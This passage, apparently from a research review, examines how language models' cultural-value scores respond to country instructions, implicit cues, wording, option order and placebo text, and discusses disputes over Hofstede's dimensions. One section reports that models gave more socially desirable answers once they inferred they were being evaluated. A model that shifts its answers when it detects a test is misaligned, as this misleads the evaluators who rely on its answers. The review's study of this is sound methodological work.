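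This test used creative writing, where details such as food and festivals can make a text seem more faithful to a culture. It therefore doesn't show that the model could also have moved further on hierarchy. The researchers tuned the strength of the intervention but not the wording of the label, so a fuller instruction might have narrowed the gap.

An implicit cue can also have more effect than a label. In the egg-basket example from Miao and colleagues, Gemini's answer changed with the Brazilian cues but not with the Brazilian label. For China, only the label changed it. The researchers suggest that the Brazilian cues may have evoked Latin America in general, while the label pointed to Brazil specifically. This is one picture and one model, but it shows why a ratio above 1 is possible. Such a ratio means that the label didn't move the model as far as it could go, so the explicit shift is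 better understood as a reference point than as an upper bound.

### How well models know other countries' norms

A model instructed to answer as someone from a country relies on its picture of that country. *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling, 2026) is the largest test of how accurate such pictures are. It used data from 25,422 people in 90 societies, who rated how appropriate 15 behaviours, such as flirting or reading a newspaper, are in each of ten situations. The researchers asked four models to estimate each society's average rating for each of the 150 combinations of behaviour and situation.

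The table shows how much each model's estimates vary between societies, as a share of the variation in the survey. It also gives the average correlation between the estimates and the survey across societies, calculated separately for each combination.

| Model | Variation compared with survey | Average correlation |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 49% | 0.27 |
| GPT-5.4 | 43% | 0.24 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 47% | 0.23 |
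| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 47% | 0.33 |

The models made societies look too similar and were often wrong about which ones were stricter. Multiplying the two columns roughly estimates the combined effect. If two societies are one point apart in the survey, a model with these average values would place them only 0.10 to 0.16 points apart in the right direction. Correcting for sampling noise raised the correlations to only 0.26 to 0.40.

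The models did much better on kissing and flirting than on talking or reading a newspaper. Eriksson and colleagues suggest that people write more openly about cultural differences in behaviour that some consider vulgar. If so, models may be poor at predicting customs that people rarely write about, such as who speaks first in a meeting.

In a smaller test, using the survey's local languages raised the correlations modestly, by 0.04 to 0.12. But Algeria and Saudi Arabia had used the same Arabic questionnaire, and no model recovered the measured differences between them in either English or Arabic.

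The human ratings are also limited, because the participants were volunteers and, on average, 70 percent of a society's sample were students. But asking GPT-5 about students barely improved its match with the students' ratings (0.30 instead of 0.28), so the makeup of the samples probably doesn't explain most of the error. The study also can't show whether the models lack the knowledge or the prompts failed to bring it out.

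These were predictions about other people rather than answers in character, but a country instruction draws on the same knowledge. How much the errors matter depends on the cue. Suppose an accurate picture of a country would shift a model's score by 0.40, but the model's compressed picture shifts it by only 0.20. If a Korean name relies on the same compressed picture, its effect is also halved, and the ratio of the two shifts stays the same. A description of the strict office doesn't rely on knowledge of any country, so its effect isn't reduced. If it shifts the score by 0.10, its relative sensitivity is 0.50 with the compressed instruction as the baseline, but would be 0.25 with an accurate one.

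Models can also exaggerate differences between countries, as GPT-5 did with power distance in Japan and the United States. In *Cultural Divergence Preservation*, Chae, Choi and colleagues (2026) call reduced differences "flattening" and inflated ones "caricature". They found that the usual measures, which compare each country's simulated answers with its real ones, can miss both. One way of prompting with detailed personas often did best on these measures but flattened differences the most in every test. A country instruction can therefore match each country well and still be an unsound baseline for comparing them.

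The model's picture of a country may also come from that country's reputation. *Silicon sampling answers with country-level assumptions, not individual attitudes* (2026) points out that a country label can move answers towards people's measured attitudes or towards what is said about them. Human raters often agree about a nation's character even when measurements of its people contradict them. One check is to give the model the wrong country's name. If the correct name brings out knowledge specific to that country, the wrong name should make the answers fit the real respondents less well.

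### Answers for a typical member of a group

A country's average may be the wrong target when the user is one particular person. In the WVS study by Zhong and colleagues, adding a respondent's profile drew GPT-5.1's answers towards those typical of the respondent's group. The researchers counted how many respondents met this condition:

‖model − group‖ < ‖person − group‖

The bars mean the distance between two sets of answers. A model that always gave the group's typical answers would meet this condition for nearly everyone, while one that reproduced each person's answers exactly would never meet it. The 50 percent human baseline comes from replacing each respondent with another member of the same group.

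The table shows the results for two pairs of smaller and larger models.

| Model | Correlation with the person's answers, no profile | Correlation with profile | Closer to the group than the person is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.510 | 0.494 | 28.0% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.336 | 0.605 | 55.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.599 | 0.550 | 69.4% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.558 | 0.617 | 83.2% |

In both families, the larger model gained accuracy from the profile, and its answers were also pulled more strongly toward the group's typical answers. To check whether this pull depended on each group's own typical answers, the researchers shuffled the group labels 10,000 times. For five of the seven models, including both larger ones in the table, the real labels produced a stronger pull than the shuffled labels on all six characteristics tested.

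Qwen2.5-7B became less accurate when given a profile but still moved towards the group. Zhong and colleagues conclude that this shift isn't a by-product of seeking accuracy, though a failed attempt at accuracy would produce the same result. A low rate isn't necessarily good, because a model whose answers are far from everyone's will also have one. Llama-3.1-8B's 28 percent probably reflects its failure to use the profile.

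The profiles gave a continent rather than a country, so the study is only indirect evidence about country instructions. If an instruction to answer as a Guatemalan has a similar effect, it will produce the model's idea of a typical Guatemalan. Suppose a user from Guatemala describes an office where juniors argue openly with the director, and the model becomes less deferential. The country instruction would probably make it more deferential, so the relative sensitivity would be negative even though the model had responded sensibly. A country instruction is therefore a poor baseline for any cue that tells the model how a user's circumstances differ from the norm in their country.

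### Describing values instead of naming a country

*Improving Cross-Cultural Survey Simulation with Calibrated Value Personas* (Abels, Fernandez Domingos and colleagues, 2026) built personas from real WVS respondents' answers to the ten items behind the Inglehart–Welzel map. A language model turned each answer into a sentence beginning with "You", and one respondent's sentences formed one persona. Twelve models then answered 35 other WVS questions as these personas, and the researchers averaged the results for each of ten countries.

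The table shows the average error as a percentage of the length of the answer scale.

| Prompt | All ten countries | United Kingdom | Iceland | Sweden | Ghana |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A typical human | 16.4% | 12.4% | 12.5% | 12.9% | 21.0% |
| A typical person from the country | 15.4% | 11.7% | 15.7% | 13.8% | 17.4% |
| Personas based on age, education and similar details | 13.8% | 10.0% | 11.4% | 11.7% | 17.5% |
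| Personas based on values | 10.8% | 8.6% | 9.7% | 9.7% | 12.1% |

Naming the country removed only about 6 percent of the error, and for Iceland and Sweden it made the answers worse. The value personas removed about a third of the error and helped most where the generic prompt did badly, as in Ghana.

The comparison is uneven because the value personas contain real survey data from the country, while the country prompt relies on what the model already associates with the country's name. The value prompts in the main test also named the country, but leaving the name out made only a modest difference, so most of their effect seems to come from the descriptions.

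These results support using a described value as the baseline for a cue about values, but the wording of a description can imply more than the researcher intended. For example, a model told that someone has voted might treat that person as very interested in politics. When Abels and colleagues didn't ask for sentences that discouraged such wider assumptions, the error rose.

An instruction to respect hierarchy could also make a model more traditional about religion or pleasure. Giving the same instruction with scenarios about indulgence could test this. If those answers shift too, the instruction affects more than power distance, and part of its effect on the power distance scenarios may come from a general traditionalism that the cue doesn't convey.

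### When accuracy doesn't matter

A researcher could reply that the baseline only has to show that a model can change its answers, even if the new answers are inaccurate. In Luther and Brown's six-country study, GPT-5's neutral answers were 87 points from the United States' scores and 255 from Japan's. When told to answer as a Japanese person, it gave answers that were 318 points from the United States' scores and 253 from Japan's. The instruction moved its answers well away from its default but brought them almost no closer to Japan's scores.

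The reply holds when the claim is only about whether the model's answers change, and the instruction calls for the same change as the cue. If a model defers readily when instructed to respect hierarchy but not after reading a description of a strict office, the description failed to produce an answer that the model can give. That conclusion doesn't depend on survey data from real employees. The instruction must still work on the same scenarios and in the same format, and the model should also follow the opposite instruction, since otherwise it may be deferring regardless of the prompt.

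Country instructions often don't meet these conditions. GPT-5's answers shifted a lot across the six dimensions combined, but this doesn't show that they can shift on each dimension, or in the direction a Japanese cue should move them. Its answers were 181 points from China's scores when it answered as a Chinese person, but only 84 points away when it answered as an Iranian. If a Chinese name had moved GPT-5 closer to China's scores than the instruction did, comparing only the size of the shifts might have made the name's effect look weaker, even though it brought the answers closer to the target.

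The reply also fails when researchers compare countries. Suppose a name shifts the answers by 0.10 for both Ghana and Japan, but the country instruction shifts them by 0.20 for Ghana and 0.50 for Japan. The relative sensitivities are 0.50 and 0.20, although the model responded equally to both names. Without human data, researchers can't tell whether the instructed shift is smaller than Ghana's real difference from the default, larger than Japan's or accurate for both.

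Within a single country, comparing a name with an explicit instruction is still useful. Researchers can compare a model's answers when the prompt contains a Korean name with its answers when it is told to answer as a Korean person, to see how much of its idea of Korea the name brings out. They need data from Koreans to tell whether that idea resembles the values of people in Korea.

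## How much of a score comes from wording, option order and chance?

Comparing the effect of a Korean name with that of an instruction only makes sense if repeating the test would give about the same scores. Psychologists call such a test reliable, though it can still measure the wrong thing. Reliability matters especially for implicit cues, because adding a cue also changes the wording of the prompt. If a remark about the office car park shifts a model's advice as much as a remark about deferring to directors, there is no reason to attribute the second shift to culture.

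### Thirty ways to introduce a question

Nguyen and Ahmad (2026) separated the effects of wording and chance in *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*. They put ten survey questions, on topics such as trust, religion, abortion and respect for authority, to 12 models. To test wording, they wrote 30 system prompts, combining ten descriptions of the respondent (such as "an average human being", "a typical person" and "a world citizen") with three tones. The standard prompts just introduce the question, the friendly ones add phrases such as "We'd love to hear your genuine perspective", and the combative ones ask for a direct answer. To test chance, they kept one prompt and asked each question ten times with different random seeds, the numbers that set the software's random choices.

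They then compared both kinds of noise with the differences between models:

Noise ratio = (s_sampling + s_wording) / s_models

Each s is a standard deviation, the last one taken across the models' average answers to the question. The table shows the two kinds of noise for seven of the models, averaged over the ten questions and divided by the spread between models.

| Model | Sampling | Wording | Questions with a ratio above 1 |
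|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.14 | 0.29 | 2 of 10 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.17 | 0.22 | 2 of 10 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Not measured | 0.57 | 1 of 10 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.40 | 0.68 | 4 of 10 |
| Phi3-Mini | 0.83 | 0.32 | 5 of 10 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.63 | 0.62 | 7 of 10 |
| Yi-6B | 1.02 | 0.65 | 9 of 10 |

Wording mattered more than chance for Mistral-7B, but less than chance for Phi3-Mini and Yi-6B. Across all 12 models, the ratio was above 1 in 49 of the 117 valid combinations of model and question. It was above 1 on six questions for GPT-4o and on two for its smaller version.

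The question closest to power distance is whether greater respect for authority would be a good thing, a bad thing or neither. It was one of the more reliable questions, with eight of the 12 models below 1, but the wording noise in Claude's answers was still 0.46 on this three-point scale, not far below the spread of 0.59 between models.

The ratio is a strict test because it uses the noise in a single answer. Averaging over 30 wordings divides the wording noise by about 5.5 if the errors are independent. Adding the two standard deviations also overstates their combined effect, since two independent errors with standard deviations of 0.5 combine to about 0.7, not 1. The ratio compares noise with the spread between models, so a value above 1 doesn't mean that the noise exceeds the differences between countries.

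Averaging over wordings can't remove the effect of something they all share, such as tone. Nguyen and Ahmad averaged over the ten descriptions within each tone, but changing the tone still moved Mistral-7B by up to 2.41 units on the Inglehart–Welzel map, a shift they consider comparable to distances between countries. Qwen2.5-3B moved by at most 0.11. Missing answers may explain part of Mistral's movement, since the model gave usable answers about God and abortion under only 18 of the 30 prompts.

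### Reversing the options

Changing the order of the answer options can also shift scores. Zhong, Yun and Sun (2024), in *Cultural Value Differences of LLMs*, gave the VSM13 to six open models under 54 invented identities, then shuffled the options while letting each keep its number. They measured the resulting shift in the dimension scores against the distances between nine countries' human scores, so that 1 means a shift as large as the typical distance between countries. The shift ranged from 0.23 for Llama 2 13B to 1.03 for Qwen 14B. For Qwen 14B and Mixtral, shuffling the options had a larger effect than asking the questions in Chinese.

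In *Break the Checkbox*, Kabir, Abrar and Ananiadou (2025) asked five models, in English, to answer ten WVS questions as a married 52-year-old man from Berlin, Dhaka or New York. The table shows how many answers exactly matched the national survey result with the options in their original order and in reverse.

| Model | Germany | Bangladesh | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 5 → 4 | 8 → 4 | 4 → 4 |
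| GPT-4 | 4 → 3 | 5 → 4 | 5 → 2 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 3 → 3 | 7 → 4 | 2 → 2 |
| Mistral Large 2 | 3 → 3 | 2 → 4 | 1 → 2 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 7 → 4 | 4 → 6 | 5 → 4 |

GPT-4o's match with Bangladesh fell by half. But the temperature was 0.7 and the results include no second run in the original order, so chance may account for some of these changes. Models may also misread a reversed scale. When 10 meant "very important", GPT-4o rated the importance of God to the man from Berlin as 6. When 10 meant "not at all important", it answered 8, which is a 3 on the original scale. It may have followed the convention that higher numbers mean more.

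Kabir and colleagues also removed the answer options, asked the models for their opinion of a statement, and told them either to take a clear stance or to express themselves freely. They conclude that models match national values better when they can answer freely. But the open versions changed the question as well as the format. "How justifiable do you think abortion is?" became a reaction to the claim that abortion is always justifiable, and questions about the respondent's ideal job became claims about what Germans find important. The results for Bengali prompts are unusable because, for all five models, the published WVS figures for the reversed and both open formats repeat the English figures from one column to the left.

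*Randomness, Not Representation* (Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) tested five models on a larger set of 180 opinion questions. Reversing the order of the options, or asking for the text of an option instead of its number, often shifted answers by more than the standard deviation between countries in the human data (0.114 on a scale from 0 to 1).

Khan and colleagues' second test comes closer to using an implicit cue. GPT-4o rewrote job applicants' cover letters to suggest one pole or the other of each Hofstede dimension, and the models rated 100 pairs of letters per dimension. Khan and colleagues then varied how they asked for the ratings. The table shows the size of the effect on three dimensions, with an asterisk where p is below 0.01.

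| Change | Power distance | Individualism | Long-term orientation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compare two letters or rate each alone | 0.025 | 0.043 | 0.053 |
| Use a scale with 4, 5 or 6 points | 0.046* | 0.069* | 0.067* |
| Answer as manager, applicant or career coach | 0.106 | 0.293* | 0.367* |
| Give reasons before the rating, or not | 0.015 | 0.178 | 0.770* |

Power distance scores look stable here, but that could be because the models barely respond to the difference between the letters, in which case the test would be no use for detecting a cue. The change of role also isn't entirely trivial, since a manager and an applicant may reasonably look for different things in a letter.

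### Text that should make no difference

The clearest early evidence that research on cultural cues must account for unrelated context is in *Large Language Models as Superpositions of Cultural Perspectives* (Kovač, Sawayama and colleagues, 2023). GPT-3.5 answered the VSM13 after short conversations about chess, history, poetry, grammar or jokes, and the topic significantly affected all six dimensions. The format of the questions (chat, computer code or a configuration file) also significantly affected all six. Opening paragraphs from Wikipedia articles on music genres affected every dimension except power distance and masculinity.

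Kovač and colleagues shuffled the answer options 50 times in each context, so option order is unlikely to explain the differences between contexts. But some of the contexts may carry values. Indulgence scores were higher after the conversation about jokes than after the one about grammar, and joking is at least loosely connected with enjoying life.

Mukherjee, Adilazuarda and colleagues (2024), in *Cultural Conditioning or Placebo?*, gave four models both cultural cues and cues unrelated to culture. The responses of every model except GPT-4 varied significantly with both kinds of cue. The word "placebo" comes from medicine, where a patient may feel better after taking a pill with no active ingredient.

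More recent placebo tests have mixed results. In *The Quine Test* (2026), repeated runs of the same questions scored 0.979 for agreement with a model's baseline, where 1 is perfect agreement. Adding an unrelated passage about ocean currents lowered the score to 0.954, and one about everyday scenes lowered it to 0.943. Adding a description of the model's own answers, which should not have changed those answers, lowered it to 0.918. The unrelated passages had about half the effect of the meaningful one. In *FinPersona-Bench* (2026), a test of financial agents, repeating irrelevant regulatory text at every step made Claude Sonnet 4.6 follow its assigned mandate slightly less well (p = 0.041).

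Other tests found that irrelevant changes to the prompt had almost no effect. *ACE-Align* (2026) reports that changing a simulated respondent's ID or the initial of their name had far less effect on cultural values than changing a real attribute, but such short edits are weak evidence of what a whole sentence would do. *Calibrating the Instrument* (2026) used a longer placebo and counted any difference below a margin of half a scale point as negligible. In 120 cases, the placebo and control groups differed by at most 0.058 points. Setting a margin is better than treating a non-significant result as proof of no effect, but a study of cues would need a margin well below the shift it is meant to detect.

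### A placebo for the strict office

A placebo edit should have the same length, position and style as the cue but no cultural content. The two descriptions below have 24 words each and would go in the same place in the employee's message.

| Version | Text |
|---|---|
| Cue | Staff address directors by title, nobody speaks in a meeting until a senior person invites them to, and juniors carry out decisions without comment. |
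| Placebo | Staff reach the car park by lift, the canteen starts serving food at noon, and the printers on each floor switch off every evening. |

Suppose a model recommends deference in 24 of 100 scenarios in the neutral condition, 29 with the placebo and 36 with the cue. The cue's content then accounts for 7 points of the 12-point shift. If an explicit instruction of similar length raises the figure to 84, the relative sensitivity is 12/60, or 0.20, when measured from the neutral condition, and 7/55, or about 0.13, when measured from the placebo. An instruction much longer than the cue would need its own placebo.

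One placebo isn't enough, because the passage about the canteen may have an effect of its own. In *Which Demographics do LLMs Default to During Annotation?* (2024), placebo details caused no systematic pattern, but some of the changes were larger than those from demographic details. Researchers can write 19 placebos and check whether the cue raises deference more than any of them. If the cue were no different from the placebos, it would have only a one in 20 chance of raising deference the most. Researchers should also write several versions of the cue, since a result for one description of an office may depend on its exact words.

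It also helps to add questions that the cue shouldn't affect. In *Persona Following Is Not Selective Control* (2026), changing only a simulated user's attitude to risk could change the model's choice of phone case colour. If the strict office changes the employee's choice of phone case too, the cue is affecting more than the employee's attitude to hierarchy.

### The smallest shift 100 scenarios can show

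Even with a good placebo, a small study can miss a real effect. Suppose a model answers each of 100 scenarios once with the placebo and once with the cue, and 30 of the answers differ. If the cue has no effect, each change is equally likely to go in either direction. A split of 20 to 10 or more uneven would then happen by chance about 10 percent of the time, and a split of 21 to 9 or more uneven about 4 percent. With the usual 5 percent limit, the smallest significant shift is therefore 21 − 9 = 12 percentage points.

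A cue with a true effect of 12 points would reach that limit only a little more than half the time. The true effect has to be about 15 points for an 80 percent chance of detecting it. The limits depend on how many answers differ.

| Answers that differ | Smallest significant shift, 100 scenarios | Shift with an 80% chance of detection, 100 scenarios | Same, 400 scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 8 points | 9 points | 4 points |
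| 18% | 10 points | 12 points | 6 points |
| 30% | 12 points | 15 points | 8 points |

Detecting the 7-point shift in the placebo example would take nearly 500 scenarios if 30 percent of the answers differ between conditions. Using the same scenarios in both conditions makes a shift much easier to detect. With a separate set of 100 scenarios for each condition and a starting point of 24 percent, the shift would have to be about 18 points to be detected.

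Running each prompt several times, or reading the model's answer probabilities directly, means fewer answers change by chance, but neither makes up for having too few scenarios.

### Refusals and answers in the middle

Scores can also shift because a model stops answering. Suppose it recommends deference in 24 of 100 scenarios and speaking up in the other 76. With a cue, it declines to answer 20 of those 76 and gives the same answers as before in the remaining 80 scenarios. The share recommending deference then rises from 24 percent to 30 percent (24 of 80) if the researcher drops the refusals, or to 34 percent if each refusal counts as half a vote for each side. Comparing only the 80 scenarios answered in both conditions gives the correct shift of zero, and the refusals need to be counted separately.

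Prompt wording can change scores even on questions of fact. In *LLMs on Drugs*, Doudkin (2025) asked GPT-5-mini 100 science questions per condition, and in some conditions told it to answer as if drunk or on drugs. Accuracy fell from 45 to 10 percent with the alcohol prompt, largely because the prompts disrupted the required answer format. A cue that makes a model's answers wordier could change a values score in the same way.

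Models tend to refuse sensitive questions more often than others. In Nguyen and Ahmad's tests, Llama 3.1 8B never gave a usable answer about homosexuality or abortion under any of the 30 prompts, and AceGPT-7B, a model trained for Arabic, never gave one about national pride. Counting these missing answers as a constant answer would have made the models look perfectly reliable on those questions. The researchers had earlier reworded the question about God to avoid AceGPT's refusals, but this made it the least reliable of the ten questions. When they restored the survey's wording, the question's median noise ratio fell from 1.45 to 0.95.

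Zhong, Yun and Sun treated unrecognisable answers as option 3, the middle one. At first, 24 percent of Llama 2 13B's answers to Chinese prompts were unrecognisable, so they had that model reply in English. Replacing answers with 3 pulls scores towards the middle. For example, if all four answers on power distance are 3, both differences in the VSM13 formula are zero and the score equals the constant C.

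Models also give middling answers on their own. *An Evaluation of Cultural Value Alignment in LLM* (2025) found that models' profiles for different countries were close together, near the middle of almost every Hofstede dimension. A middle answer may reflect a balanced view, uncertainty or evasion, and readers can't tell which from the number alone.

Removing the middle option creates a different problem. Khan and colleagues asked GPT-4o to compare saving lives in 11 countries. It chose "no preference" every time on a five-point scale, but favoured some countries over others on a four-point scale with no midpoint. A forced choice can make a slight leaning or an arbitrary habit look like a value. But GPT-4o may have learned that "no preference" is the acceptable answer about human lives, which would hide any leaning it has. For the employee's dilemma, researchers could run the scenarios with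 and without an option such as "either would be fine" and check whether the cue has an effect in both versions.

### When a model can tell what the test measures

Some prompts state their purpose, as in *Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?* (2026), where the system prompt says that the model is taking part in "a cultural values evaluation". A questionnaire can be easy to recognise even without such a statement. *Projective Psychological Assessment of Large Multimodal Models Using Thematic Apperception Tests* (2026) describes earlier work in which GPT-4, Claude 3 and other models gave more socially desirable answers once they had seen enough items to infer that they were being evaluated.

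*Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior* (Song, Choi and colleagues, 2025) tested how well models recognise which personality trait, or which of the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's ten basic values, a question measures. It did not cover Hofstede's dimensions. Seven models identified the trait or value behind standard questionnaire items with average F1 scores of 0.69 to 0.83, but the average was 0.09 for replies to realistic requests for advice.

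The models' value profiles also differed between questionnaires and replies to real users. Two versions of the same values questionnaire ranked a model's values similarly, with an average correlation of 0.74. The correlation fell to about 0.3 when Song and colleagues compared either version with the probabilities the models gave to different replies to real users. People's questionnaire answers did help predict which replies they identified with.

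The researchers disguised the items to test whether recognition explains the difference. "Is talkative" became a description of someone who keeps a conversation going after others have run out of things to say. With the disguised items, the intended trait explained 24 percent of the variation in answers on the personality questionnaire, down from 49 percent. On the values questionnaire, the share fell from 53 to 43 percent, which could be chance. Models seem to answer more consistently when it is clear what an item is about. But the new description sounds more tiresome than "talkative", so some of the change may come from the difference in meaning.

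This is another reason to keep words such as "authority" out of scenarios about power distance. Making the two options equally respectable also helps, because a model then can't pick the better-sounding answer, whatever the test appears to be about. *Quantifying and Mitigating Socially Desirable Responding in LLMs* (2026) does this for personality tests by matching the desirability of the statements in each pair.

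Recognition could also distort the comparison between cues and instructions. Song and colleagues told models to answer as, for example, an older person or someone with right-wing views. On the longer values questionnaire, the answers shifted in much the same direction as real differences between such groups, with an average similarity of 0.60 on a scale from −1 to 1. For the probabilities of replies to users, it was −0.03. An instruction that works well on an obvious questionnaire may therefore have no predictable effect on advice. If researchers test instructions with transparent questions and cues with disguised ones, the cues may look weak only because their test was harder to recognise.

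## Do Hofstede's dimensions mean the same thing for a model as for people?

Researchers still disagree about how well Hofstede's dimensions summarise differences between countries. If power distance isn't a coherent construct even in people, a score on it can hardly show that a model has taken up high power distance values. Some objections to the dimensions are also stronger when the respondent is a model.

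### The dispute about people

The best-known criticism of Hofstede's model is a 2002 article in *Human Relations* by Brendan McSweeney, who called the model a triumph of faith and a failure of analysis. He argued that the employees of one company can't represent whole nations, and that some national samples were very small despite the total of 117,000 questionnaires. In Pakistan, the two rounds of the survey reached 37 and 70 people. He also rejected the assumption that national culture must explain whatever differences remain between people with the same employer and similar jobs.

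Hofstede (2002), in *Dimensions do not exist*, replied that most of this was old, and repeated his answers to five standard criticisms.

| Criticism | Hofstede's answer |
|---|---|
| Surveys are a poor way to measure culture | They shouldn't be the only way |
| Nations are the wrong units | True, but researchers can rarely compare any others |
| One company can't represent a country | Matched groups are enough to measure differences between countries |
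| The IBM data are old | The differences have centuries-old roots, and recent replications show no loss of validity |
| Four or five dimensions are too few | New ones are welcome if they are independent and agree with outside data |

Hofstede's main defence is that the scores agree with evidence from outside IBM. In the early 1970s, he gave some of the same questions to 362 managers from about 30 countries who worked for other organisations. The main country differences reappeared, and translation could not explain them because everyone answered in English. The 1980 edition of his book listed about 90 significant correlations with other data, such as income inequality, and the 2001 edition listed more than 400. That is substantial support, though it is hard to judge without knowing how many correlations were tested. He also concedes that replications usually confirm most but not all of the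 dimensions, and that different replications confirm different ones.

In *How Not to Do Cross Cultural Analysis*, McSweeney (2010) checked a case study that Hofstede had used in several publications to show the scores' predictive power. The case study explained and predicted nothing when tested against data from different countries and periods.

Hofstede regarded his dimensions as constructs, ideas that researchers invent to explain and predict behaviour and should drop when they no longer do so. He used to write "culture doesn't exist" on the board for new students, and he thought the same of values and dimensions. By the same standard, a model's power distance score is useful if it predicts how the model will answer new questions about hierarchy.

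The French researcher Philippe d'Iribarne, who studies how organisations work in different countries, objects that Hofstede's labels are too broad, because accepting hierarchy inside a company is not the same as accepting it throughout society. He adds that most societies contain more or less antagonistic groups, and that people produce shared meanings as well as receive them. Hofstede considered the two approaches complementary, and said that he had provided a skeleton and d'Iribarne the flesh.

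Michael Minkov, who identified the indulgence dimension, has since proposed a more drastic revision. Using a new survey of nearly 53,000 people in 56 countries along with older data, he found that individualism is robust but concluded that power distance is a facet of it rather than a separate dimension. He also found that uncertainty avoidance lacks internal consistency. If he is right, a test that reports power distance and individualism separately partly measures the same thing twice.

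The country scores are also changing. Hofstede's older figures put the United States 45 points above Japan on individualism, but The Culture Factor's 2023 update puts the United States at 60 and Japan at 62. Going by the new scores, a model has no reason to give Japanese users more collectivist advice than it gives Americans.

### From countries to people

Even an accurate country score can mislead when applied to one person. Assuming that a pattern among groups also holds among their members is called the ecological fallacy. The invented example below uses two VSM13 questions on power distance. The first number in each pair is how often a person thinks subordinates are afraid to contradict the boss, and the second is how unimportant the person finds being consulted. Both run from 1 to 5, and higher numbers raise the power distance score.

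| Country | Four people's answers | Average |
|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 1), (1, 3), (3, 1), (3, 3) | (2, 2) |
| B | (2, 2), (2, 4), (4, 2), (4, 4) | (3, 3) |
| C | (3, 3), (3, 5), (5, 3), (5, 5) | (4, 4) |

The average answers to the two questions correlate perfectly across the three countries, but within each country the correlation is zero. In country A, people who answer 3 to the first question are no more likely than those who answer 1 to find consultation unimportant. A researcher could fairly combine the two questions into a score for countries, but no personal trait of "power distance" connects one person's two answers.

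Hofstede built his dimensions from country averages, so they could easily fail to describe individuals. *Fashion Founded on a Flaw* (2013) discusses Paul Brewer and Sunil Venaik's charge that researchers, teachers and trainers widely misuse national dimensions, largely by projecting them onto individuals.

Meta-analyses by Vas Taras and colleagues indicate how much a country score can reveal about a person. In 2010 they combined 598 studies with more than 200,000 participants and found that individuals' scores on Hofstede's original four dimensions had an average correlation of about 0.18 with work-related outcomes. The correlations were strongest for emotions and weakest for job performance. A later analysis of 558 studies found that about 80 percent of the variation in cultural values lies within countries.

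If 80 percent of the variation is within countries, knowing a person's country reduces the typical error in guessing their values by only about 11 percent (1 − √0.8). Even if two countries' averages are two standard deviations apart on the scale of country averages, a large gap, the people in them overlap considerably. If values follow a bell curve in both, a random person from the lower-scoring country will score above a random person from the higher-scoring one about a quarter of the time. A single answer is even harder to predict, because it also depends on the question.

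Guatemala's power distance score of 95 gives a model little reason to assume that a user who lives there thinks juniors should defer. Models learn from text about nations as well as people, and may pick up the country-level association between hierarchy and collectivism. A model would commit the ecological fallacy if it used that association to infer from a description of a strict office that the employee puts family before career.

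### Do the questions move together?

It isn't obvious which pattern a model's answers should follow, because a model is neither a country nor a person. Researchers can at least check whether answers to questions meant for the same dimension change in the same way when the prompt changes.

Hofstede's dimensions, as measured by the VSM13, often don't mean the same thing for a model as for people. In Luther and Brown's six-country study, for example, Llama 3.1's power distance score fell 25 points when it was told to answer as an American and rose 35 points when it was told to answer as a Japanese person. The fall matches a one-step change in the answer to either the question about fear or the one about having two bosses. The rise matches a one-step change in the answer to either the question about respect or the one about being consulted. The two instructions therefore seem to have changed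 answers to different questions, although both changes count as power distance.

The scenarios within a dimension look more coherent. When Dierking and colleagues trained models towards one pole of a dimension without using any questions about work or family, the models also chose that pole on questions about work and family. Something connects these scenarios, though it may be just a preference for options that involve deferring.

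No published test seems to settle whether a cue shifts a model's answers consistently across different kinds of scenarios. A researcher could give the model descriptions of 20 offices that vary in strictness, then measure the shift in deference separately for scenarios about bosses and scenarios about grandparents. If the offices that produce the most deference to bosses also produce the most deference to grandparents, the cues are affecting something broader than office etiquette. If the two sets of shifts are unrelated, their sum doesn't measure a single dimension.

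### A culture of their own?

Hu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Instrumental and Substitutive Paradigms*, argue that models have patterns found in no human culture, which they call "machine culture". They gave eight tasks to American and Chinese systems in English and Chinese, with 100 runs per condition. For the text tasks, they used GPT-4o and Baidu's ERNIE 4.5. The tasks concern styles of thinking and feeling rather than Hofstede's dimensions, but psychologists have found that East Asians and North Americans differ on most of them.

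Part of the argument is that one model can score higher than another on two opposing tendencies at once. Models rated possible reasons why an employee keeps arriving late. North Americans tend to favour explanations about the individual, and East Asians tend to favour explanations about the group or situation. ERNIE rated both kinds of explanation higher than GPT-4o did.

| | Individual causes | Collective causes | Difference |
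|---|---|---|---|
| ERNIE 4.5 | 4.75 | 3.17 | 1.58 |
| GPT-4o | 4.67 | 2.81 | 1.86 |
| Prompts in Chinese | 4.68 | 3.05 | 1.63 |
| Prompts in English | 4.74 | 2.93 | 1.81 |

The last column, which is not in the paper, makes the result look less strange. GPT-4o favours individual causes over collective ones by a wider margin than ERNIE does, as the human studies would suggest. ERNIE may give higher ratings to everything. People also differ in this habit, and subtracting one rating from another largely removes its effect. The VSM13 formulas also use differences between question scores.

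Subtraction doesn't correct every result. Models also rated how often they would ideally feel excited or calm. Americans typically want more excitement than Chinese people do, and Chinese people want more calm. ERNIE, a Chinese model, exceeded GPT-4o by 0.65 points on excitement but, as the published averages imply, by at most 0.35 on calm. It therefore leaned towards excitement even in relative terms. Asked in English, ERNIE gave calm the maximum rating in all 100 runs, which Hu and colleagues attribute to training that rewards a relentlessly positive assistant. A cue that should raise the rating can't do so when it is already at the maximum.

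A forced-choice task gives the clearest mismatch between models and people, because a habit of rating everything highly can't affect it. Given a seagull, the sky and a dog, East Asians more often pair the seagull with the sky, where it flies, while Americans more often pair the two animals. GPT-4o paired items by relationship, as with the seagull and the sky, more often than ERNIE did (8.10 against 6.04 on the task's scale), and ERNIE did so less often in Chinese than in English.

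Two language models provide little evidence for a theory of machine culture. Hu and colleagues also treat it as incoherent that the Chinese system drew fewer objects in landscapes but listed more when describing pictures. Baidu's iRAG-1.0 made the drawings and ERNIE wrote the descriptions, so the inconsistency is between two systems. Still, a model can resemble one culture on one task and another on the next, so a power distance score that matches China's is no reason to expect the model's other answers to look Chinese.

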